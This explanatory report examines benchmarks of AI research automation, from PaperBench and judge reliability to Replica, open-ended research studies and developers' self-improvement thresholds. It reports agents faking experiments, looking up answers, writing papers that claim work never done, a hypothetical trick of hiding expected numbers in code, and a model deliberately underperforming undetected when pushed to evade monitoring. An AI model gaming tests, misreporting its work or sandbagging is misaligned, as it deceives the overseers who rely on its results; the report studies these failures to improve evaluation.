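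| | Code | Execution | Results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 12 hours, 20 papers | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, 36 hours, 20 papers | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Best human attempts, 48 hours, 3 papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The participants also earned most of their marks for code. They received 72.4% of the code credit but matched less than a tenth of the results. Some may have run out of time, since experiments come last and can take days. But their scores show that code can satisfy most of a rubric and still be far from a working replication.

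### Ten papers in OpenAI's safety tests

OpenAI still runs PaperBench in its safety assessments of new models. In November 2025, it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on ten of the 20 papers, chosen because each needs less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. The model had no web access, ran at the "Extra High" reasoning setting, and scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model. In December, GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point lower on a ten-paper subset with the same data limit, running at the lower "high" setting, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A week later, GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than both, again at Extra High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

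The one-point difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max means little, because the models ran at different reasoning settings and a single paper can move the average of ten papers by several points. OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow on small sets of problems.

These results rank OpenAI's own models, but they aren't directly comparable with the series that began with 21.0%. The ten papers may be easier than the other ten, since small datasets usually make for shorter experiments. Even if the ten had been drawn at random, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average on them would typically differ by about 2 points from its average on all 20. The agents of April 2025 could also browse the web. OpenAI doesn't name the judge in its descriptions of the later tests, and the choice of judge can change a score considerably.

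### Qwen's 93%

The highest published PaperBench scores are for the Code-Dev variant, so they do not show that the full benchmark is nearly solved. In the table that Qwen released with Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, the row labelled "PaperBench" lists 93.0% for that model and over 80% for three others. A note below the table specifies PaperBench Code-Dev, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Each score is the average of three BasicAgent runs of up to 12 hours each.

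Code-Dev is a cheaper version of PaperBench that Starace and colleagues released with the full benchmark. The graders don't run the submission, and the judge marks only the code criteria. This removes the need for GPUs and cuts the cost of grading from about $66 to $10 per paper. It also saves money by allowing shorter runs, since a 12-hour run by o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as a noisy first indication of how an agent would do on the full benchmark.

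| Model | Date | Version | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, IterativeAgent | April 2025 | full | o3-mini | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | April 2025 | Code-Dev | o3-mini | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | August 2026 | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% |
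| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |

Qwen's 93.0% and the original 21.0% come from different tests. The closest starting point is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, which makes the rise about 50 points instead of 72. That is still a very large improvement in 16 months, even if the scaffold and the judge also changed. Four of the five models in Qwen's table also scored above the 72.4% of code credit that the human participants earned. But the participants attempted only three of the papers, were graded by a different judge, and had to spend part of their time getting experiments to run.

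The top scores in the table are too close to establish a ranking. In April 2025, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BasicAgent and o1 in IterativeAgent varied so much from paper to paper that its margin of error was about 4 points. Scores near 100% have less room to vary, so the margin is probably smaller now, but Qwen3.8-Max leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only 2.5 points. The Qwen team also produced these scores and has an interest in the result.

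### What 93% might be worth on the full benchmark

For o1, Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between its scores on Code-Dev and on the full benchmark. The square of that number is 0.23, so differences in the Code-Dev score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. The straight line that best fitted the data was

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05.

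At 93%, the line gives 0.45 × 0.93 + 0.05 = 0.469, or about 47%. This illustrates how far apart the two numbers can be, but it is not an estimate of what Qwen3.8-Max would score.

The line is fitted only to results from o1, which averaged 43.4% on Code-Dev and rarely got its experiments to run. The data include no agents that write nearly all of the code correctly, and such agents are probably better at running it too. The line closely matches o1's average (24.5% against an actual 24.4%) because a line fitted by the usual method always passes through the average of its data.

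The line also gives impossible or implausible scores at the top of the scale. It predicts that an agent with a perfect Code-Dev score would get 50% on the full benchmark, however well its experiments ran. Yet Starace and colleagues point out that if all of the code were truly correct, running it would produce the expected results. Code criteria also carry slightly more than half of the weight, so 93% of the code credit should be worth roughly 48 to 52 points on its own. The line predicts 47% for an agent with that much code credit, which is at or below what the agent would score if none of its code ran.

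A submission that earns 93% on Code-Dev could thus score anywhere from about 50% to over 90% on the full benchmark. The score depends on whether the software installs on a clean machine, whether training runs finish in the time allowed, and whether the results agree with the paper. Some errors appear only when the code runs. In the image-classifier example, suppose the agent's code shuffles the training images but not their labels. Each part of the program might look right to a judge, but the classifier would learn nothing. The submission might keep every point on Code-Dev, but it would lose the marks for matching results on the full benchmark.

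Qwen's scores are good evidence that current models can turn a method's description into code that another model rates highly, but they don't show how often that code would reproduce the paper.

### When the judge changes

Starace and colleagues tested their judge by building a second benchmark, JudgeEval, from partial replications of five papers. Four of the papers came from PaperBench and one from a small set used during development. Some of the replications were new, and others were modified versions of the papers' original code. Experts graded every criterion by hand, and the researchers compared several models' grades with the experts'.

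The far more expensive o1, at $830 per paper, reached an F1 score of 0.84, hardly better than the 0.83 of the o3-mini judge. But the accuracy of o3-mini depended on the kind of criterion:

| Kind of criterion | F1 score of o3-mini | F1 score of random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Result match | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Execution | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Code development | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The judge checks a result by comparing numbers in an output file with those in the paper, but to check code it has to decide whether a program it can't run would do the right thing. Some of these decisions are easy. For one paper on reinforcement learning, the program must rescale a reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down, which the judge can check by reading a few lines. Others require following data through many files. The judge was least reliable on the code criteria, and Code-Dev consists entirely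 of these.

Claude Opus 4.6 is much newer than o3-mini and may well be a better judge, but Qwen's note doesn't include a comparison with human graders. Changing the judge can move scores by more than the gap between leading models. Suppose a submission really meets 85% of its code criteria. A lenient judge that accepts 98% of correct work and 50% of incorrect work would score it at 91% (0.98 × 85 + 0.50 × 15). A strict judge that accepts 85% of correct work and 10% of incorrect work would score it at 74%. These error rates are invented, but they show how two judges that both agree with experts most of the time could score the same code 17 points apart.

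In Qwen's results, the new judge, Opus 4.6, gave Qwen3.8-Max 93.0%, so it rejected no more than 7% of that model's work, counted by weight. Opus 4.6 is therefore either accurate on good code or lenient in general, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. It doesn't approve everything, since it gave Qwen3.7-Max 64.8%. It also didn't obviously favour models from its own maker, as Anthropic's models came third and fourth.

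Researchers could test Opus 4.6 as a judge on JudgeEval, which Starace and colleagues published for this purpose. A good result would make Qwen's scores more credible but would not confirm them, because the test covers only five papers and its submissions date from early 2025 or before. Code from a 2026 agent may be tidier and contain errors that are harder for a judge to spot. Starace and colleagues also did not test their judge with submissions designed to fool it, leaving that to later work.

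Scores from April 2025 and August 2026 are only roughly comparable until someone grades the same submissions with both judges. Differences in judging could plausibly account for 10 or 20 points of the 50-point rise on Code-Dev, but are unlikely to account for all of it. Comparisons within Qwen's table are safer because the same judge graded all five models, although a lenient judge makes strong models look more alike than they are.

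### Papers older than the models

In April 2025, Starace and colleagues thought contamination had most likely not affected their results, because the papers were so recent, but they expected that it might affect later models. The original code for almost all the papers is online, and it had been public for about two years when Qwen tested its models. The benchmark is public too, so a model may have seen both the code and the grading criteria during training.

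Memorized code would not guarantee a high score. According to Starace and colleagues, a paper's original code is often incomplete or contains bugs, and it lacks the script that PaperBench requires to run all the experiments. An agent would have to fill the gaps and assemble the parts. But a model that has memorized the main algorithm has already done much of the hard part, which would help most on the code criteria. The full benchmark offers some protection that Code-Dev does not, because memorized code must still run and produce the right numbers.

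It is unclear how many points memory adds to PaperBench scores. On SWE-bench Verified, disguising familiar projects lowered three models' scores by between 6 and 11 points. The effect on PaperBench could be smaller, because a replication may run to thousands of lines, while a bug fix is often a few lines that a model can recall exactly. It could also be larger, because popular methods get copied into many other projects, which gives a model more chances to learn them. Such copying can also help an agent legitimately, just as having seen similar code helps a researcher.

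Agents can also look up code during the test. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and checked the suspicious runs by hand. This would miss an agent that found a copy of the authors' code at an address not on the list. BasicAgent comes with a web browser, and Qwen's note on PaperBench doesn't mention checking for forbidden pages. Newer agents have often looked up answers on SWE-bench Pro when they could, so this omission matters more than it would have in 2025.

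The judging procedure leaves another way to cheat, though there is no evidence that any agent has used it. The agent can read the expected numbers in the paper. When the judge checks whether results match, it sees the output files and the script that started the run, but not the rest of the source code. An agent could therefore hide the paper's numbers in a program that writes them to a file during the clean rerun. It would lose marks for code, because the judge reads the source when grading that part, but it might gain marks for results. This was clearly not a problem in April 2025, because agents earned almost nothing for results. If agents score high on matching results, someone would need to check how their programs produced the numbers.

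Starace and colleagues kept another set of papers for internal use. If both sets were equally hard and a model scored 93% on the public papers but much lower on the internal ones, memorization would be a likely explanation.

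## Tests that come closer to research

An agent reproducing a published paper has a known result to aim for and a method that presumably works. Other tests give less of this help, and the most demanding ones use questions with no published answer.

### Raising a score

Wijk and colleagues released RE-Bench in November 2024. It consists of seven machine learning engineering problems with no fixed solution. The agent tries to make a program or a trained model as fast or as accurate as possible, and a grading program scores the result. Human experts worked on the same problems under the same time limits. The agents of the time were ahead of the experts after two hours but behind them when both had longer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes this as the general pattern for agents of 2024 and 2025 on AI research tasks.

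The likely reason is that the easy gains come first. An agent can write and test several well-known improvements while a person is still reading the code. Once these run out, progress depends on working out why an attempt failed and trying something different, which early agents did badly. OpenAI's o1 stalled in a similar way on PaperBench.

Later agents still rely heavily on standard improvements. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had 12 hours and eight powerful GPUs to improve on an existing model in each of 25 scientific tasks. They mostly used the same general engineering techniques and rarely tried anything specific to the scientific problem.

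The toolbox can still produce high scores, however. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no newer comparison of agents with experts on these tests, but METR's results give some indication of how they compare. On four of the five RE-Bench problems still in METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.6 usually matched the average expert's score after about eight hours of work. The average expert's lead at longer time budgets had therefore largely gone by early 2026, unless the model had learned these public problems in training. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other score-raising tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

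Unlike much research, all these tasks come with a number that shows whether a change helped, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work.

### One figure in one hour

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes Replica, a test that Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built at the AI company Inherent from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. Each of the 310 tasks gives the agent a paper with one results figure blacked out, and 60 minutes to produce that figure from its own experiments. The agent has internet access but only a seventh of one GPU, so it often has to run a smaller version of the experiment.

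Deciding what to shrink takes judgement. In the invented image-classifier paper, an agent could cut the training set from a million images to ten thousand and still test whether discarding mislabelled images helps. Switching to a dataset without labelling errors would also make the experiment faster, but it would no longer test the paper's claim because there would be no mislabelled images to discard.

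Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the hidden figure. The judge, GPT-5.5, then had ten minutes to inspect the agent's code, its log and the original figure. It gave a mark between 0 and 1 on each of five criteria:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
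- scientific integrity, which means following the instructions and not cheating

The score is the plain average of the five criteria, so an agent with no marks for integrity could in theory still get 80%, though a faked experiment should also lose marks on other criteria.

An agent that has read the paper knows roughly what the hidden figure should look like, which makes shortcuts tempting. Falck and colleagues found these examples by reading attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

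| What the original figure tests | What the agent did instead |
|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing agent can use skills it learned while exploring to solve new tasks | Wrote the library of skills by hand, including skills that solve the new tasks |
| Whether improvements that a coding agent finds by modifying itself also help other models | Skipped the search and hard-coded an agent that the search had supposedly found |
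| Whether a network can learn to produce a rhythmic signal | Steered the network towards the signal from the start, then picked the moment in training that looked best |
| Whether a model trained on low-temperature data can predict forces at high temperature | Generated both sets of data with a command that had no temperature setting |

In each case, the figure could look right even though the experiment no longer tested the claim. The researchers looked for examples where these agents scored furthest below their own, so the table doesn't show how common such shortcuts are.

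### Faraday and its 200 practice attempts per task

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, the agent that did better in these examples, on Replica. Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, and it plans the work while GPT-5.5 does much of the coding. During training, Faraday attempted the tasks, a GPT-5.5 judge scored the attempts, and the training procedure made the choices that led to high scores more likely. In the task with the rhythmic signal, Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network instead.

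Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of the science tasks. The 73% is weak evidence of general skill, because Faraday had trained on those 242 machine learning tasks and the other two models had not. Based on the published batch sizes, Faraday went through the whole set about 27 times with eight attempts per task each time, or over 200 attempts at each task.

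The 68 science tasks are a fairer test, because Faraday did not train on them. Faraday came first on 60% of them, which is a clear lead, since three equally good agents would each come first on about a third. The margin of error is about 12 points, or somewhat more because some tasks share a paper. Faraday's lead in average score is narrower, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5 working alone.

A more serious problem is that the comparison used the same judge Faraday had been trained to satisfy. Some of its lead could come from having learned this judge's preferences. Falck and colleagues tried to give GPT-5.5 the same advantage by having Claude Opus 4.8 use the judge's feedback to rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds. The final instructions hardly raised its score. This is some evidence that Faraday learned something beyond a few judge preferences that could be written into a prompt.

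Falck and colleagues also collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had a PhD or were working towards one. In 76 of these rankings, the participants ordered six attempts at the same task from best to worst without knowing which model had made them. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, two rankings agree on a share (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs:

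| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The judge with itself, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge with a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 50% |

The researchers picked tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. But the judge's consistency does not prove that it is accurate. The low agreement between people also suggests that experts have no firm shared standard for a good replication under these conditions.

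In the other 41 rankings, participants compared one attempt each by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5, and placed Faraday first 29 times. The researchers had included only cases where the judge scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 higher than both rivals' attempts. The result therefore supports the judge's scores when they clearly favor Faraday, but as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average. Inherent built both the test and the winning agent, so the best check would be for outsiders to rank randomly chosen attempts.

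The judge's marks only partly support Falck and colleagues' claim that Faraday is a more rigorous scientist than its rivals. On the training tasks, Faraday only matched Claude on integrity and on following the paper's method. It scored higher on the other three criteria, partly because it ran more thorough experiments.

### When models train on the test

Falck and colleagues estimate that papers from three leading machine learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks like these a year. If developers routinely train on them, scores on PaperBench and similar benchmarks will probably rise. Some of that rise would reflect real skill, because practice at filling gaps in a paper and scaling down its experiments can help a model with new papers, as Faraday's results on the science tasks suggest. But a high score would no longer show how a model handles a kind of work it hasn't practised.

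Training also rewards any cheating the grader misses. Poolside's model learned to look up answers on SWE-bench Pro because the tests accepted them. Falck and colleagues hope that a judge that reviews the whole attempt will be harder to exploit than a fixed set of tests, which is plausible because their judge can read the log and rerun the code. But Faraday trained for more than 600 steps against very similar judges, which gave it many chances to learn what they miss. A different judge that wasn't used in training would be more likely to catch any cheating it learned.

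### Two questions from unpublished papers

An agent is less likely to have practiced a research question, or memorized its answer, if the answer is unpublished. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent and asked researchers who wrote the original paper to review the agent's result as they would a conference submission.

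They preferred this to ordinary peer review, which can make agents look better than they are. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones. Review decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

The "Personas" question was whether one can split a language model's personality into separate traits, and measure and control them by changing the model's weights. The "TabPFN" question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent didn't have the right answers for the new data, and had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly.

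The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for GPUs and full web access. They could get feedback from an AI reviewer that was given only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened to fix a scaffold fault, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for clearer writing.

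The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
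| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried several of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent instead offered a simpler alarm, which Nguyen considered a copy of existing methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

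David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits without a good reason and measured them in a possibly circular way. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then counted words typical of that trait in the model's output. The count could rise just because the model had picked up the vocabulary. Africa did find one result noteworthy. Earlier work had found that a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow area can start to misbehave more broadly, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

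### Where the agents went wrong

Both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when the first tests failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data. It never looked for a new approach, though it had over 100 hours left. The Personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a researcher with time and money left would normally run a stronger test before giving up on a good idea.

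The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The result therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers can already recognise bad research, or that agents only need to learn to use their feedback.

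The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the failures. This agent found a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It also had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. As in the first run, its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. This makes it less likely that one model or scaffold caused the failures, though the second run covered only one of the two questions.

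### How much two rejections can show

A count of two failures is very weak evidence of an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures are compatible with any success rate up to about 78%.

The reviews and logs are stronger evidence than the count, because they show the same mistakes across different questions and models. However, the reviewers were co-authors of the study, had spent months on their own answers, and knew that an AI had written the papers. The study also discloses that its core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These biases could have affected how the researchers explained the failures, but they probably didn't make the reviewers judge good papers to be bad. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which is enough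 for rejection without review.

The agents had less time than the original authors, but they didn't use all their resources, and each had to answer only one question from the original paper. The results apply to ambitious questions at the level of a top conference, and agents may do better on smaller extensions of existing work. Kirgis and colleagues also note that nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions rather than on raising scores.

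### Fifteen questions from practising scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more questions and newer models in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or past ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. One task is to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results become useless. About half of the tasks, including this one, have no single score to improve, and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

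The scientists also specified what a successful paper would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. Unlike in PaperBench, the agent receives all the conditions in advance, so it can't fail because of one it didn't know about.

Nine agents wrote a paper on each question. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it considered its work unfinished. Submissions took about 14 hours on average. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra wrote eleven of the 21 papers that passed this check, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four.

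The standard is very strict because a single failed item fails the whole paper. Suppose an integrity rubric has 30 items and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would pass the whole check only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). A judge that wrongly failed 2% of items would reject 45% of flawless papers. Lee and colleagues averaged four gradings per item, but this doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. Many published papers might also fail such a check.

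The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also scored best on integrity. Favouritism may partly explain its 11 passes and the second place of another OpenAI model, but it can't explain why all 15 of GPT-6 Astra's papers fell short of the full standard.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 of its papers, which is surprising because Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the same model. The results differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also looked for deliberate deception, whereas Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between a paper and its code. Nguyen noticed that the TabPFN paper described its alarm in two incompatible ways, an inconsistency that Lee and colleagues would probably have counted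 as a failure.

Both teams saw agents check their own work too leniently, stick with failing approaches and reduce the scope of the task. The earlier study used two questions and two models, and the newer study makes it less likely that those choices explain the weaknesses.

### Choosing plans and analysing data

Some studies test parts of research separately. In *SciΠvot* (2026), models and people see the record of a real project and choose between two plans for continuing it. The right answer is the one that follows a senior researcher's correction. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who were new to the projects chose correctly in 182 of 248 cases, or 73.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could therefore score well below 100% and still match them. The participants could ask an AI assistant to explain the record, so their result is not a purely human baseline.

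Choosing a plan is hard partly because an idea can look better on paper than in practice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an earlier pair of studies in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. A test that scored only the proposals would have favoured the model. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher.

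Agents do better when the question is already fixed and the task is to analyse data. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared two agents with human research teams that had estimated effects on the same seven outcomes. The agents tried more ways of analysing the data than the teams did, and their estimates mostly stayed close to the human range. The exception was an outcome that combined several survey questions into one scale. Human teams used theory to choose which questions to combine, while both agents tended to combine a more uniform set. The overall agreement with human estimates is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

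## How AI developers measure research automation in their own work

AI companies also measure how much their models help with the companies' own research. A model that speeds up AI research could lead to its successors sooner, so OpenAI and Anthropic have each defined a degree of acceleration that would concern them. In September 2026, each reported that its latest models had not reached that level.

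### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have helped in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either a research agent better than any human scientist, or several months in which OpenAI makes generational improvements, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

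If a model is rated Critical for self-improvement, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A High rating requires only stricter security. The framework already requires the same security for models rated High in biology or cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, is at least High in both. A High rating for self-improvement would therefore have added no formal duty, so OpenAI had little reason to avoid one, apart from the attention it would attract.

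The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold comes too late, because progress at five times the usual pace could add up to about three years' worth before anyone declared that pace sustained. This estimate assumes about seven months at the faster pace (5 × 7 = 35 months of progress), while three months would produce only 15. The threshold's phrase "several months" could mean either, which supports the essay's other complaint that nobody can measure the threshold as written. But a superhuman research agent would also count as Critical, and one could appear earlier.

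The essay instead proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. METR would need much longer tasks to measure this, since two working months are about 334 hours and no task in its January 2026 suite takes people more than 30 hours.

OpenAI's High threshold concerns a model's effect on researchers. The company could estimate that effect directly by comparing researchers who have the model with those who don't, as Becker and colleagues did with software developers. It instead relies on tests of separate tasks in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

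### Four tests for GPT-5.2

In December 2025, OpenAI used four tests to conclude that GPT-5.2 was below High.

| Test | The agent's task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Make a code change that an OpenAI employee once made | Best score of any model tested |
| MLE-bench | Build machine learning models for past competitions | About level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| PaperBench | Rebuild ten published papers | One point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
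| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Find the causes of 20 problems that had held up OpenAI's work | Below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which led with 8% |

OpenAI PRs works like SWE-bench, in which a model gets a written request and hidden tests check its code, but it uses OpenAI's private code, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. MLE-bench takes 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. In one competition, the model has to identify molecules from rotated pictures. The agent gets a GPU and usually 24 hours, and its score is the share of competitions in which it would have won at least a bronze medal.

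Each problem in OpenAI-Proof Q&A had delayed a major project by at least a day. The agent receives the code and records of the experiments and has to explain, for example, why a model suddenly performed worse. The best model scored 8%, which means it solved fewer than two of the 20 problems on an average attempt.

OpenAI wrote that these results allowed it to rule out a High rating, but did not explain what score would have changed that conclusion. GPT-5.2 scored at or near the top on the other three tests, so its very low scores on OpenAI-Proof Q&A were probably the clearest evidence that it still lacked some capability.

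### Five new tests for GPT-5.6

Seven months later, OpenAI dropped that test after a review found that some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Those problems lowered the scores, as the unfair tasks in SWE-bench Verified did. They probably didn't change the conclusion about GPT-5.2, though. Even if half of the 20 problems had been unsolvable, the leading model would have solved only 16% of the rest.

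OpenAI also dropped Monorepo-Bench, which was close to saturation and had not been among the tests for GPT-5.2. PaperBench and OpenAI PRs are missing from the new set as well. OpenAI gives no separate reason for either, but says it wanted more realistic tasks that cover a piece of work from start to finish.

| New test | The agent's task | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Share of bugs resolved |
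| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness and speed |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality in less time | Share of the training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model on a given benchmark within five hours | Share of the gap to a reference version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 competition problems, some from 2025 and 2026 | Rank among reference solutions |

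Some of these scores are hard to translate into research ability. In NanoGPT, the score is

(t₀ − t) / t₀,

where t₀ is the original training time and t is the time after the agent's changes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it needs 27.62% of the original time and is about 3.6 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would score 90% and a 52-fold one 98%, so very large gains look small on this scale. OpenAI warns that success on such a small model does not show that an agent could design and run the training of a leading one.

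In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent trains a base model further and gets full marks if the result matches a version already trained to follow instructions. Doing better than that version earns nothing extra, so the score can't measure any further improvement. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models often relied on a few strategies and, at higher reasoning settings, sometimes overfitted to the test, which lowered their results.

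The revision of MLE-bench also changed how agents are scored. The original compared agents with human medal winners. The new version ranks an agent's solution against a set of strong solutions that OpenAI generates beforehand with extra computing power. OpenAI considers this more informative, but a high rank no longer shows how the agent compares with people, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

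OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. When it updated two of them in August, it skipped the tests for this. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the new GPT-5.6 Sol had performed much like the July version on several general tests. That is reasonable for a small update, but the August rating adds no new evidence.

### GPT-6 Astra and the 41 bugs

GPT-6 Astra took the same five tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in debugging and in training small models, and strong results in writing low-level code. OpenAI's stated evidence that Astra was still below High is the model's debugging score of 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. Each bug had taken OpenAI's researchers hours to days.

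OpenAI describes Astra's score as below its "indicative threshold" for High but does not state the threshold. It must be at least 33 of the 41 bugs, so Astra was between one and nine bugs short. The margin of error on 41 tasks is about 13 percentage points, or five bugs. If the threshold is near 80%, the test is too small to show whether Astra is above or below it. An appendix about two smaller GPT-6 models instead describes Astra's result as below the *Critical* threshold.

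A rating of "not High" also needs different evidence from a rating of "High". OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or longer runs might bring out more. Such results can prove that a model has reached a threshold, but to conclude that Astra falls short of one, OpenAI has to assume that its tests came close to Astra's best performance. The same system card describes experiments in which Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, deliberately underperformed without being caught. This doesn't show that it would do so unprompted, but it makes low scores somewhat less reassuring.

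Even a precise debugging score would not show whether Astra has the effect of a mid-career assistant. If a researcher spends a quarter of the week on bugs and Astra takes over 78% of that work, the researcher would save about a fifth of the week, minus the time spent checking the repairs. A researcher who rarely debugs would save almost no time.

### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic's criterion is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the overall rate of research progress. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that this had not happened.

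This criterion is closer to what people worry about than any set of tasks, and a developer would meet it well before reaching OpenAI's fivefold pace. But it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. If a company doubles its progress in a year when it also doubled its computing power and hired many researchers, AI caused only part of the gain. He and colleagues faced the same problem with far simpler data on pull requests, and their methods gave widely different estimates. A sustained doubling can also be detected only after it has lasted for some time, so task-based tests remain useful as an earlier warning.

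### Code, leadership and interns

The two companies have published other figures that sound more dramatic than their threshold ratings.

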